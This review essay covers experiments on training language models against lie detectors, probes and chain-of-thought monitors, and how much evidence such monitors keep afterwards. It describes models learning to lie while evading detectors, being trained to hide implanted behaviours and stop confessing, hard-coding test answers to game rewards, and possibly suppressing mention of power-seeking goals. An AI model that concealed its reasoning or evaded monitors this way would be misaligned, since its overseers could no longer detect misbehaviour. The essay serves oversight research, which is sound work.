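For a probe, the evaluator also has to decide whether to refit it to the trained model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the harmfulness of a model's answers to 100 test requests fell only when the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, and linear and non-linear probes gave similar results. But a refitted probe is a different detector. To judge how much a pass the model has already received is worth, the evaluator needs the miss rate of the exact probe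 that produced it. Fitting a new probe to the trained model shows whether the information is still there for a better detector to find.

### Cundy and Gleave's lie detector

Cundy and Gleave ran the most detailed of the early experiments. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples generated with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each example pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one, as in the entertainment app example. They count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts something earlier in the conversation, which largely avoids disputes about labels. They used 5% of the examples to fit the detector and set its threshold, 90% to train the models and the last 5% to test them.

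Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and some used versions with 1 billion and 3 billion. The detector influenced training only through the preference labels. A simulated labeller chose between the two answers to each question at random, with odds that depended on their rewards. An undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. A detected lie should have won about 12% of the time according to the paper's formula, but the paper gives 5%. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the language model then learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. GPT-4o judged whether the final answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

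The detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it caught in the data, had the largest effect. With a sensitivity above 90%, models of all three sizes mostly told the truth. Below about 75%, the share of lies jumped to more than 85%. When the researchers trained the reward model on the exact rewards instead of the labeller's noisy choices, the jump came at a higher sensitivity, so a more accurate reward model requires a better detector to keep the language model honest. The change is steep enough that two training runs whose detectors differ by ten points of sensitivity can end up on opposite sides of the jump, so retained evidence measured at one setting may not apply to another.

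The strength of the KL regularization, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, mattered much more with a detector that caught about 70% of lies than with one that caught about 90%. With the weaker detector, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying down towards zero. Under a weak penalty, about 90% of the responses were undetected lies, and the writing deteriorated as well.

These results come from GRPO, an on-policy method in which the model writes several answers to each question during training and learns from their scores. The researchers also tried DPO, an off-policy method that learns from fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their responses at realistic levels of detector sensitivity. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, they lied in fewer than 10%, however weak the penalty was. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference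 to exploration, since a model trained with GRPO learns which of its own answers earn a high reward. They add that DPO usually learns less effectively, though seldom by so wide a margin.

The model that lied in 93% of its responses was trained using GRPO with a detector whose clean reading was worth little even before training. That detector missed 43% of lies and hardly ever flagged the truth, so a clean reading provided about 1.2 bits of evidence, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 bits for the detector that caught 95% of lies. After training, almost every lie passed the detector, so a clean reading was worth practically nothing.

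A lower threshold could have caught some of these lies, but the paper doesn't give pass rates at lower thresholds, so an evaluator can't work out how many bits one would recover. The evaluator would also need to choose the new threshold on one set of trained models and test it on another, since the best threshold for a model already known to lie may be useless on the next one.

### Two limits on that result

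After training, Cundy and Gleave gave each model's answers to the original model and applied the probe to the original model's activations. Training could therefore lower a score only by changing the text of the answers. A probe in everyday use would read the trained model's own activations, which training can also change. Cundy and Gleave plot scores from the trained models' activations for 100 examples in an appendix, but they give no miss rates for them. Their main results thus measure how well the text of the lies evaded the detector, and the retained evidence for a probe on the deployed model could be higher or lower.

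The experiment also had no control group trained without a detector. The researchers set each threshold on about 300 examples, which were too few to choose a sensitivity below 50–60%, so even their weakest detector caught about half the lies. The closest substitutes for a control group were the original model, which lied in 22% of its responses, and a version after supervised fine-tuning, which had not learned to lie at a substantial rate, but neither had been through reinforcement learning.

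Without that arm, the 93% can't be attributed to the detector. With no detector, the simulated labeller would have preferred each lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a model trained on those labels might have lied just as often. We don't know how many of its lies the original probe would have caught. If it had caught 57%, pressure would have caused the whole 1.2-bit loss. If it had caught only 10%, most of the loss would have come from drift.

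One comparison gives partial evidence on this. The researchers tested all the GRPO models with the same fixed detector, which caught about 80% of lies in the dataset. It was more likely to flag answers from models trained with less sensitive detectors. Lies were easier to detect when the training detector had flagged fewer of them, which is expected if the models learned to evade detection and is not obviously explained by drift alone.

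### The same method on models up to 405 billion parameters

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, 2026) repeated the experiment on five Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models from 600 million to 32 billion. A fixed penalty allows models of different sizes to drift by different amounts, so they adjusted the penalty during training to bring every model to the same divergence from its reference. They varied the detector's sensitivity from 60% to 99%.

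At a 99% detection rate, undetected lies made up 34% of the responses from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. The decline with size was statistically significant for both model families at detection rates of at least 80%, and noisier at lower rates. The researchers had not been sure of this result in advance, because larger models give a probe clearer activations but also make better reward models, which could learn more of the labeller's blind spots.

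The 14% is encouraging as a trend, but it also implies a large loss of evidence. If a detector catches 99% of lies, its miss rate is 0.01, and a clean reading is worth at most 6.6 bits before the model is trained against it. For the 405-billion-parameter model, 14% of responses were undetected lies. If every other response was a lie that the detector caught, the miss rate would be 0.14, and if some were honest, it would be higher. So if the researchers counted undetected lies at the same threshold as in training, a clean response from this model is worth at most 2.8 bits, or 43% of the original value. For the smallest model, the limit is 1.6 bits, or 23%. The true values are probably well below these limits, because a model that mostly tells the truth has few detected lies, so the missed ones make up a larger share of its lies.

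Hollinsworth and colleagues, like Cundy and Gleave, scored the responses on the original model's activations. They also fitted a new probe to each trained model's activations, and the rate of undetected lies stayed the same, within the variation between random seeds. This makes the results less likely to depend on which model's activations are used, but it doesn't show how well the original probe would work on the trained models' activations.

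Their results also show why the experiment needs the aligned models. When they fitted detectors to two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat, with thresholds that still caught 90% of lies, the share of honest responses flagged rose from 0.3% to between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and from 1.9% to between 43% and 67% for Qwen. A clean response is worth 1.7 bits at the worst of these rates and 3.3 bits at the best. Similarly, a detector fitted to other models' text and set to high sensitivity flagged more than half of the truthful responses written by a trained 8-billion-parameter model. Training changes how a model writes, so an evaluator who reuses the old value of *a* may overstate what a pass is worth even if *b* has not changed.

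### Audits of models trained not to confess

The lie-detector experiments count responses, whereas *AuditBench* tests whole models, which is closer to what someone deciding on a release needs. *AuditBench* trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either conversations that displayed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hard-codes the answers to programming tests and presents the result as a complete solution.

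Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them against confessing. One method only showed the model good examples of keeping quiet, and the other also penalized confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession, the collection has 56 models. The researchers then measured the behaviour again, in 50 scenarios for each model. Every model still displayed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so the training against confession had not removed it.

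Confessions became much rarer, and penalizing them had a larger effect than using examples alone. The size of the drop depended on how often a model had confessed beforehand. All the models trained on documents had confessed often, but most of those trained on conversations had not confessed reliably.

To test auditing, the researchers had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and then make ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The average success rate was 51.3% for the models that were easiest to audit, which learned from documents and were trained to keep quiet only through examples. It was 22.2% for the hardest, which learned from conversations and were penalized for confessing.

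The two groups differ in how they acquired the behaviour as well as in how they learned to conceal it, so the fall from 51.3% to 22.2% should not be read as the effect of pressure. The researchers also did not audit any models that had skipped the training against confession. It is fairer to compare only the models trained on documents, which all acquired the behaviour the same way. Among these, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits where the training against confession used only examples and in 82.6% where it used penalties. Tools that read activations did worse. On average, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the examples-only group but lowered it by 3.5 points in the group with penalties. The effect of the change in training therefore depended heavily on the detector.

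The collection contains no benign models, so nobody can calculate *a* from these audits, but the success rates limit how much evidence a failed audit can provide. If the agent never accused a benign model, a failed audit would provide log₂(1/0.487), or 1.04 bits, for the easiest group and 0.36 bits for the hardest. Real audits would provide less, because the agent always makes ten guesses and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which, if any, is right.

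### What small organisms can show about frontier models

Both of the lie-detector papers suggest that larger models are easier to probe. Cundy and Gleave found that their detector's AUROC rose steadily from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested how well probes coped with changes in writing style and found no steady trend. The probes' robustness score rose from 0.652 at 1 billion parameters to 0.759 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion, so extrapolating from the two smallest models would have predicted the wrong direction. Training the probes on more varied text restored their performance at 27 billion parameters, so the decline came from how the researchers had fitted the probes and not from a lack of information in the larger model. A trend across sizes may therefore hold for one way of building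 a detector and fail for another.

Frontier models are also trained differently from the models in these experiments. Cundy and Gleave doubt that frontier developers could keep the KL penalty as strong as it was in their experiments, since recent training methods for reasoning models use weaker and weaker penalties. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that developers are finishing models with relatively less training on human preferences and more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They did not test reasoning models. They also call their setting somewhat contrived, because the conversation contains the facts that expose each lie, so a monitor that read the text would outperform the probe.

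The use of model organisms could bias the measurement in either direction. Researchers usually implant a flaw with short, narrow training, which *AuditBench* warns may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerged gradually, and this would make detectors look better than they are. The incentive to deceive in DolusChat is stronger and more consistent than a developer would knowingly create, which would make evasion look more common than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it isn't safe to treat the retained evidence measured on small organisms as either a lower or an upper limit for a frontier model.

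A bad result on small organisms is still a strong reason to doubt a clean reading from a larger model that went through the same training. The Llama results don't rule out that the larger model did better, but a developer who claims it did should have measurements at several sizes. A good result is weaker evidence. Even if none of 20 independent organisms learned to evade the detector, the true rate of evasion could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and that figure applies only to organisms like the ones tested.

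The most relevant model organisms would be copies of the frontier model itself, taken before the detector's results first influenced it. A developer could implant flaws in these copies and then put them through the real training with and without the detector. This takes a lot of compute, though less than it may sound, because it repeats only the last stage of training. Each GRPO run in Cundy and Gleave's experiment took about 16 hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, 20 misaligned and 20 aligned models in three arms would need 3,840 processor-hours, compared with the roughly 2,800 used for the runs in their paper. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained even the 405-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight such processors by compressing the original model's weights.

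Evaluators should vary how the models are trained as well as their size. *AuditBench* recommends testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind best resembles a future frontier model, and a tool that works on one kind can fail on another. This will produce several values for retained evidence, and evaluators should report each one with the pressure applied. If the values were 60%, 45% and 5%, reporting only their average of 37% would hide the case in which the detector had almost stopped working.

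## Checking that a held-out detector is still independent

Developers who want to train on a detector and still have a test they can trust usually hold out other detectors, which they don't use in training or model selection. Training favours models that pass the detectors it uses, so passing those is weak evidence of alignment. Passing a held-out detector should still be about as informative as it was before training.

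Holding out detectors works only if they catch most of the misaligned behaviour that the training detectors miss, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. They may not, even if training doesn't degrade them, because two detectors can share blind spots from the start. Suppose each detector misses 10 of 100 misaligned models, including 6 that both miss. Training against the first detector corrects the 90 models it caught and leaves the other 10 unchanged. The held-out detector misses 6 of those 10, so its miss rate among the models that are still misaligned is 0.6 instead of 0.1. If 90% of aligned models pass, a clean reading now provides 0.58 bits of evidence that a model is aligned instead of 3.17, although the detector responds to each of the 10 as it did before. If its errors had been independent of the first detector's, it would have missed only 1 of the 10, and a clean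 reading would still provide 3.17 bits.

A separate danger is cross-degradation, in which training on one detector changes the model in a way that makes another detector less accurate. One example is Schulz's "feedback spillover", in which pressure on a model's answers also changes its reasoning. Developers can also accidentally train on a held-out detector. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can put accidental pressure on supposedly held-out properties in many ways, and that evaluations can then be radically misleading.

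### Six detectors and one coding task

A 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong measured cross-degradation directly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on short programming problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it passed a public test, so the model could cheat by hard-coding the expected answer. A detector scored each response for suspicion from 0 to 1, and the researchers reduced the reward in proportion to that score. In many runs, a suspicion score of 1 cancelled the whole reward. Other runs used half that penalty or raised the penalty gradually from zero.

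The study used six detectors. Four were language-model monitors that rated the response. The weak monitor was Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.9 on example hacks, and the strong one was DeepSeek's chat model, with 0.99. Each had two versions, one given only the final output and one also given the reasoning. The other two detectors were activation probes, one for deception in general and one for reward hacking on these problems.

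In each run, one detector contributed to the reward, and the researchers measured the effect on all six. Control runs had no detector penalty. The probes read the original model's activations, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, so any loss in their accuracy came from changes in what the trained model wrote.

The researchers called a detector evaded if its average suspicion score for hacks fell, and degraded if it became worse at distinguishing hacks from honest solutions. They measured degradation with *d*′, the number of standard deviations between the average scores of hacks and honest solutions. A *d*′ of zero means the detector can't distinguish the two. They averaged both measures only over runs in which the model hacked more than 10% of the time at some point.

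Most detectors degraded slightly even in the control runs, probably because the model hacked more as training went on. After the researchers subtracted this drift, the effect of training on one detector still depended heavily on which detector it was:

| Detector in the reward | Effect on how well the others separated hacks from honest solutions |
|---|---|
| Either probe | All four language-model monitors degraded strongly, perhaps more than the other probe did |
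| Weak monitor | The probes seemed to degrade |
| Strong monitor | Most of the other detectors improved |

The researchers say they could not have predicted even the direction of the effects between probes and monitors. A developer who holds out a probe because it works so differently from a text monitor is therefore guessing that it will stay independent.

When the model learned to evade one version of the weak monitor, most of the effect carried over to the other version. Training against the language-model monitors slightly lowered the probes' suspicion scores for hacks. The reverse seemed less common, though the margins of error were wide. The model rarely evaded the strong monitor. When it lowered that monitor's suspicion score, the weak monitor's score fell by at least as much, so a weak monitor would be a poor final check on a model trained against a strong one of the same kind. This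 result rests mostly on small changes, such as a score of 0.9 instead of 1.0, and the researchers describe applying it to larger changes as extrapolation.

Training against one monitor can greatly weaken others. In one run, the model trained against the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. The *d*′ of the strong monitor that read the same material fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. By the end, the weak monitors and both probes could not distinguish hacks from honest solutions.

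### What the damage does to a clean reading

In that run, the weak monitors stopped rating the hacks as suspicious. The strong monitors still did, but they also began rating honest solutions as suspicious. Both changes lower *d*′, but they affect the value of a clean reading very differently.

To see why, suppose that the scores of honest solutions and of hacks are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Before training, their averages are 3.75 apart, and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. The table compares three changes that training could cause. The last column shows the value of a clean reading after the evaluator resets the threshold to 5% false alarms.

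| Change during training | *d*′ | *a* | *b* | Bits at the old threshold | Bits at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 0.95 | 0.018 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Hacks and honest solutions both score 2 lower | 3.75 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 5.75 |
| Hacks score 2.5 lower | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Honest solutions score 2.5 higher | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 3.48 | 0.54 |

If every response looks less suspicious, the detector can still distinguish hacks from other responses as well as before, but it misses nearly half the hacks at the old threshold. Moving the threshold recovers all the lost evidence. The LessWrong study found that evasion spread between detectors more than degradation did, and it suggests that developers could still make good use of an evaded held-out detector by recalibrating it after training. The study leaves open how seriously to take that result.

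If honest solutions look more suspicious, as they did to the strong monitors, moving the threshold is a mistake. At the old threshold, only 20% of honest solutions pass, but so few hacks pass that a clean reading is still worth 3.48 bits. Moving it to restore the usual false alarm rate reduces that to 0.54 bits.

An evaluator who knows only that *d*′ fell to 1.25 can't tell which case applies. Both *a* and *b* have to be measured on labelled responses from the trained model, at the threshold the evaluator will use. For future work, the researchers are considering a measure closer to this, namely how often a held-out detector would fail to catch a reward hacker at the end of training.

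The paper's experiments used only one starting model, trained a few dozen times in one environment, and many of the samples were small. The paper advises against placing much confidence in any single correlation, and has no explanation for why some detectors degraded less when they were in the reward than when they were held out. It expresses more confidence that degrading a strong monitor also degrades a weak one, and that probes and language-model monitors affect each other less than language-model monitors affect one another. It recommends that anyone who relies on a held-out detector have evidence or theory to show that training won't degrade it. Other experiments suggest that concealment learned under pressure from a monitor can also carry over to tasks the model never saw in training, so holding out tasks doesn't guarantee independence either.

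Detectors in the study tended to degrade gradually, so a developer who consults the held-out detector a few times during training has a better chance of noticing the problem than one who waits until the end. But if the developer adjusts training in response to the results, the detector is no longer held out, and each result counts towards the leaked bits.

### Held-out probes and new probes

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found almost no sign that training on probes ruins other probes. The experiments used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, that had no alignment training. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote five responses to a toxic internet comment. A detector picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the model learned from these pairs through DPO. The detector was either a text classifier, a single probe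 or the average of ten probes.

After training, Wehner and Fritz tested two held-out probes, which they had fitted to separate data beforehand, and two new probes, which they fitted to the trained model's activations:

| Detector used in training | Toxic responses after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
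| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses 23% of the time. The held-out probes worked less well after training against the text classifier than after training against other probes. This is evidence against the expectation that a held-out detector is safest when it differs most from the training detector. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer responses based on their probe scores encourages it to keep the features that the probes read.

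The pattern did not recur when Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the loss during supervised fine-tuning. The held-out probes then had an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.947, compared with 0.957 after the same fine-tuning without a probe. Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy and come from a single random seed. Their preference training also used fixed pairs of responses, and Cundy and Gleave saw much less evasion with that kind of training. The results are therefore encouraging for mild pressure, but we can't infer from them what a long run of on-policy reinforcement learning would do.

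A developer who has no held-out probe could fit a new one after training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expects this to work if the probe used in training stayed fixed. He is more worried about refitting that probe every hundred steps or so, because that might produce a model whose internals no probe can read. He also suspects that refitting makes the training more effective, which would make developers more tempted to do it.

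*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. After training against continuously refitted probes, new linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. For dishonesty they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The models trained against sets of 16 non-linear probes did about as well as those trained against a single linear probe, so the information had not moved to a form that only a more complex probe could read.

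These figures come from labelled examples of the same kind that the researchers used to fit the training probes. They show that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text. They don't measure how often the probes miss the trained model's own remaining lies or harmful answers, which an evaluator needs to know to judge how much a pass is worth. The paper also leaves open whether the result would hold under stronger optimization.

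### A test across detectors

A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed a direct check that uses several methods of detecting misalignment and a set of models with known flaws, such as *AuditBench*. Researchers would train the models against one method, then measure how much less often the models display their flaws and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting those flaws where they remain.

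The first measurement shows what the training achieved, and the second shows what it made worse. To judge how much a pass is worth, the evaluator also needs aligned models that went through the same training and, for each misaligned model, a copy trained without any detector. With the copies, the evaluator can tell whether training against one detector degraded the held-out one (cross-degradation) or both would have missed the same models anyway (a shared blind spot).

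In the invented results below, the evaluator starts with 40 misaligned models, and 90% of aligned models pass the held-out detector throughout. The third column covers only the copies of models that kept their flaw.

| Models that keep the flaw | Held-out detector misses | Misses on the same models' copies | Bits in a pass | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3.17 | Still independent, as far as the sample shows |
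| 20 of 40 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.58 | Training degraded the detector |
| 20 of 40 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.58 | The detectors share a blind spot |
| 4 of 40 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Unknown | Too few models to tell |

The first result supports using the held-out detector, but a pass may be weaker evidence than the observed miss rate implies. Two misses in 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 28%, so a cautious evaluator would count a pass as 1.7 bits. Either of the next two results makes the detector unusable as a final check, but the remedies differ. If training degraded the detector, the developer could reduce the optimization pressure or train on something else. If the detectors share a blind spot, less pressure won't help, and the developer needs a different kind of held-out detector.

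The last result provides very little evidence about the held-out detector, although it looks like the best of the four. Training removed the flaw from 36 of the 40 models, leaving only four misaligned models to test the detector on. Catching all four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, at which a pass would provide less than 0.8 bits of evidence. The more often training removes the flaw, the more misaligned models the evaluator needs at the start.

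Developers also have to run the test in the direction they plan to use. In the LessWrong study, training on a probe degraded the strong monitor, but training on the strong monitor did not have the same effect on the probe. Six detectors give 30 ordered pairs, and more combinations if developers train on several at once. The study suggests that testing every combination would be prohibitive, and expresses hope of finding rules that predict which detectors degrade together. Until such rules exist, developers can at least test the combination they intend to use.

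### Whether to keep a detector back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for training on several detectors at once. Ideally, the easiest way to evade one detector would be easily caught by another used in training, and by several more that are held out. The author thinks it may be very important to hold some detectors out, but also finds it plausible that, with enough variety, developers could train on all of them and be much more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour.

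Commenters objected to that last step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, wrote that developers must keep some test that they never train on, and must not train on anything remotely similar to it. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate, and would prefer several such tests. Another commenter replied that developers need a held-out test to tell whether good behaviour is more likely than hidden misbehaviour. Without one, they can't use any reading to settle a disagreement about whether training raised the base rate.

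The post's author answered that developers can also reason about the training set-up itself, and compared them to parents, who seldom leave out part of a child's upbringing to check how the rest is going. The author conceded that the analogy is imperfect. A stronger reply is that a less independent final check might be worth accepting if it lets developers train away much more bad behaviour. Suppose training on an additional detector raises the base rate of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but also raises the held-out detector's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.3. A model that passes is then 67% likely to be aligned, instead of 50%. Both rates have to be measured, and the miss rate can only be measured with a test like the one above.

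People who agree on holding out a detector still disagree about which one. Bronson Schoen, commenting on a post by Nanda, described a causal order that runs from a model's internals through its chain of thought to its behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals, but after training on the internals there is nothing further upstream to check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that the reverse might also work, with developers training on internals or reasoning and evaluating behaviour over longer periods. The LessWrong results give little support to either order as a general rule, since training against probes also damaged text monitors, and training against weak text monitors also damaged probes.

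Nanda's February 2026 post defends research on using model internals in training. He argues that every alignment method optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals. Using internals might also make it easier to specify certain goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons. He expects the outcome to depend on what else the model could learn. If the model can earn the reward only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be extremely robust. If the model could also learn a good solution, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn.

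Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily show whether concealment occurs, but that they would also need to show that the broken tool had mattered. He added that "internals" covers many methods, so if linear probes stop working, non-linear probes or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. He also doubts that internals have been shown to be useful as a final test, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

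A more specific disagreement, which would be easier to settle by experiment, is over how to train against a probe. A developer can adjust the model directly along the gradient of the probe's score, or only include the score in the reward. Nanda finds the second method less worrying. A commenter guessed that it would be worse for held-out probes, because following one probe's gradient will mostly break that probe, while a reward pushes the model towards changes that evade other probes too. The published results so far fit the commenter's guess. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used gradients and found that new probes still worked, whereas the LessWrong study used rewards and found damage to other detectors. But the two experiments also differed in their models, tasks and ways of reading the probes, so they are weak evidence on this point.

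In another online discussion, someone proposed that if a model learns to game a detection tool, developers can keep trying until they find a more robust one. A critic asked how they would know whether they had succeeded, since they mostly can't tell whether they have made progress or "just trained away" the signal. The proposer agreed that such iteration is difficult and requires paranoia. Testing detectors against each other on model organisms avoids part of this difficulty, because the experimenters know which models still have the flaw. This only works for flaws that someone knows how to implant, and to verify without using the detectors being tested.

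## Accidental pressure on the chain of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI disclosed that errors in their reinforcement learning had exposed models' chains of thought to the systems that set the reward. Neither company had meant to train on this reasoning, so they had not prepared matched models trained with and without that pressure. They had to judge afterwards, from their existing records, how much less a monitor's clean reading was worth.

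### Why ungraded reasoning is informative

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe written reasoning as a unique opportunity to look for intent to misbehave. They also warn that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

OpenAI gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought should stay informative as long as nobody grades it. A model loses no reward by writing down a plan to cheat if the reward depends only on the result. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer, so the text tends to contain the reasoning the model uses. Both reasons weaken once a grader can see the chain of thought, because the model can then gain or lose reward for how its reasoning looks.

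In an early test, OpenAI told a coding agent to make all the unit tests pass in a partly finished repository. A monitor read the agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. In March 2025 the company reported that models penalized for reasoning about such attempts learned to hide their intent. BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals* brought this finding to a general audience.

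OpenAI has since built three kinds of test for monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify some aspect of a model's behaviour. Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer. Outcome tests check whether the monitor can tell that the result has some property, such as being a hack.

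OpenAI has released code for the score it uses, g-mean², which is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it passes, or (1 − *b*) × *a*. A score of 0.81 could come from *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, which makes a clean reading worth 3.17 bits, or from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.19, which makes it worth 2.4 bits. A steady score therefore rules out a collapse, but the miss rate can still nearly double if false alarms disappear at the same time.

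### What OpenAI checked

OpenAI shared a draft of its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and ran it on records of earlier training. OpenAI found that some graders, which are language models that score transcripts for the reward, had received the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

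OpenAI compared scores from graders that saw the reasoning with scores from graders that didn't. The two kinds of graders agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. OpenAI also measured monitorability over the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. It then repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found monitorability unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so that model lacks the comparison that would best separate the effect of grading from ordinary drift.

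In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on properties of the reasoning such as how confident it sounded, and found that the amounts of reinforcement learning it tried did not change them. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading did in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research mostly agreed.

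### What those comparisons could have missed

The comparison between graders can't detect an effect smaller than the disagreement caused by rewording a prompt. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that two graders that can't see the reasoning would disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

Redwood describes a scenario consistent with everything OpenAI published. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for goals its developers don't share. The grader penalizes only those trajectories, and during training the model stops mentioning the goals. The rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score doesn't change.

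For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 trajectories in every 100,000. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, which matches the 1% it uses in a footnote. Even such a small share can amount to a lot of training, because frontier runs are very large. In that footnote, Redwood supposes a run of ten trillion tokens, of which 1% of 1.5% is 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks even this could be more reinforcement learning, on a more capable starting model, than in almost any published research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI treats the size of the run as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

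The separate experiments only partly fill this gap. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but points out that training may change different properties at different speeds. A model might stop mentioning a rare, heavily penalized topic long before its reasoning starts to sound more confident overall.

GPT-5.4 Thinking also did well on a test of controllability, which measures how often a model can change its reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding a certain word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, it followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. This suggests that grading did not give the model much deliberate control over its reasoning. But a model can learn to leave out one topic without being able to follow instructions about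 others, so the result does not rule out Redwood's scenario.

Redwood would have liked OpenAI to publish the average difference between the two kinds of grader's scores, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This measure resembles Lee and colleagues' pressure ratio and has the same weakness. A uniform bonus would raise it without changing the model's behavior. The spread of the differences would be more informative, and Redwood uses it in its own rough scaling estimate.

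Neither statistic would reveal a penalty that applies to one trajectory in 1,000 unless the sample was very large. An evaluator could look for such a penalty directly by collecting or writing transcripts whose reasoning mentions misaligned goals and checking whether the grader scores them lower than the same transcripts without the mention. Redwood acknowledges that OpenAI's staff may already have read enough trajectories to know that its scenario did not happen. The staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

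### What the 80% covers

Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the negative update that the reviewer would otherwise have made about the risk of deploying these models. In a hypothetical case where news of the grading alone would have raised the estimated risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it back down to 1.2%. The 80% is neither the probability that the reasoning is still monitorable nor the share of information, in bits, that a clean reading retains.

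The estimate concerns deployment risk, which depends on what a misaligned model could do as well as on whether anyone would notice its goals. Even in Redwood's scenario, the model would probably still reveal in its reasoning that it was about to take a damaging action, so a monitor could catch the action about as well as before. The grading would have done more harm to the search for misaligned goals. Evaluators should therefore discount a clean reading more heavily when checking for such goals than when checking only whether a monitor would catch a harmful act.

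The 80% figure also leaves out some risks that OpenAI's evidence does not reduce. The reviewer tentatively estimates a 3% chance that grading taught the models to suppress talk of power-seeking goals or other worrying things. If it did, OpenAI may have missed evidence of misalignment, and the problem could spread to later models trained partly on these models' outputs.

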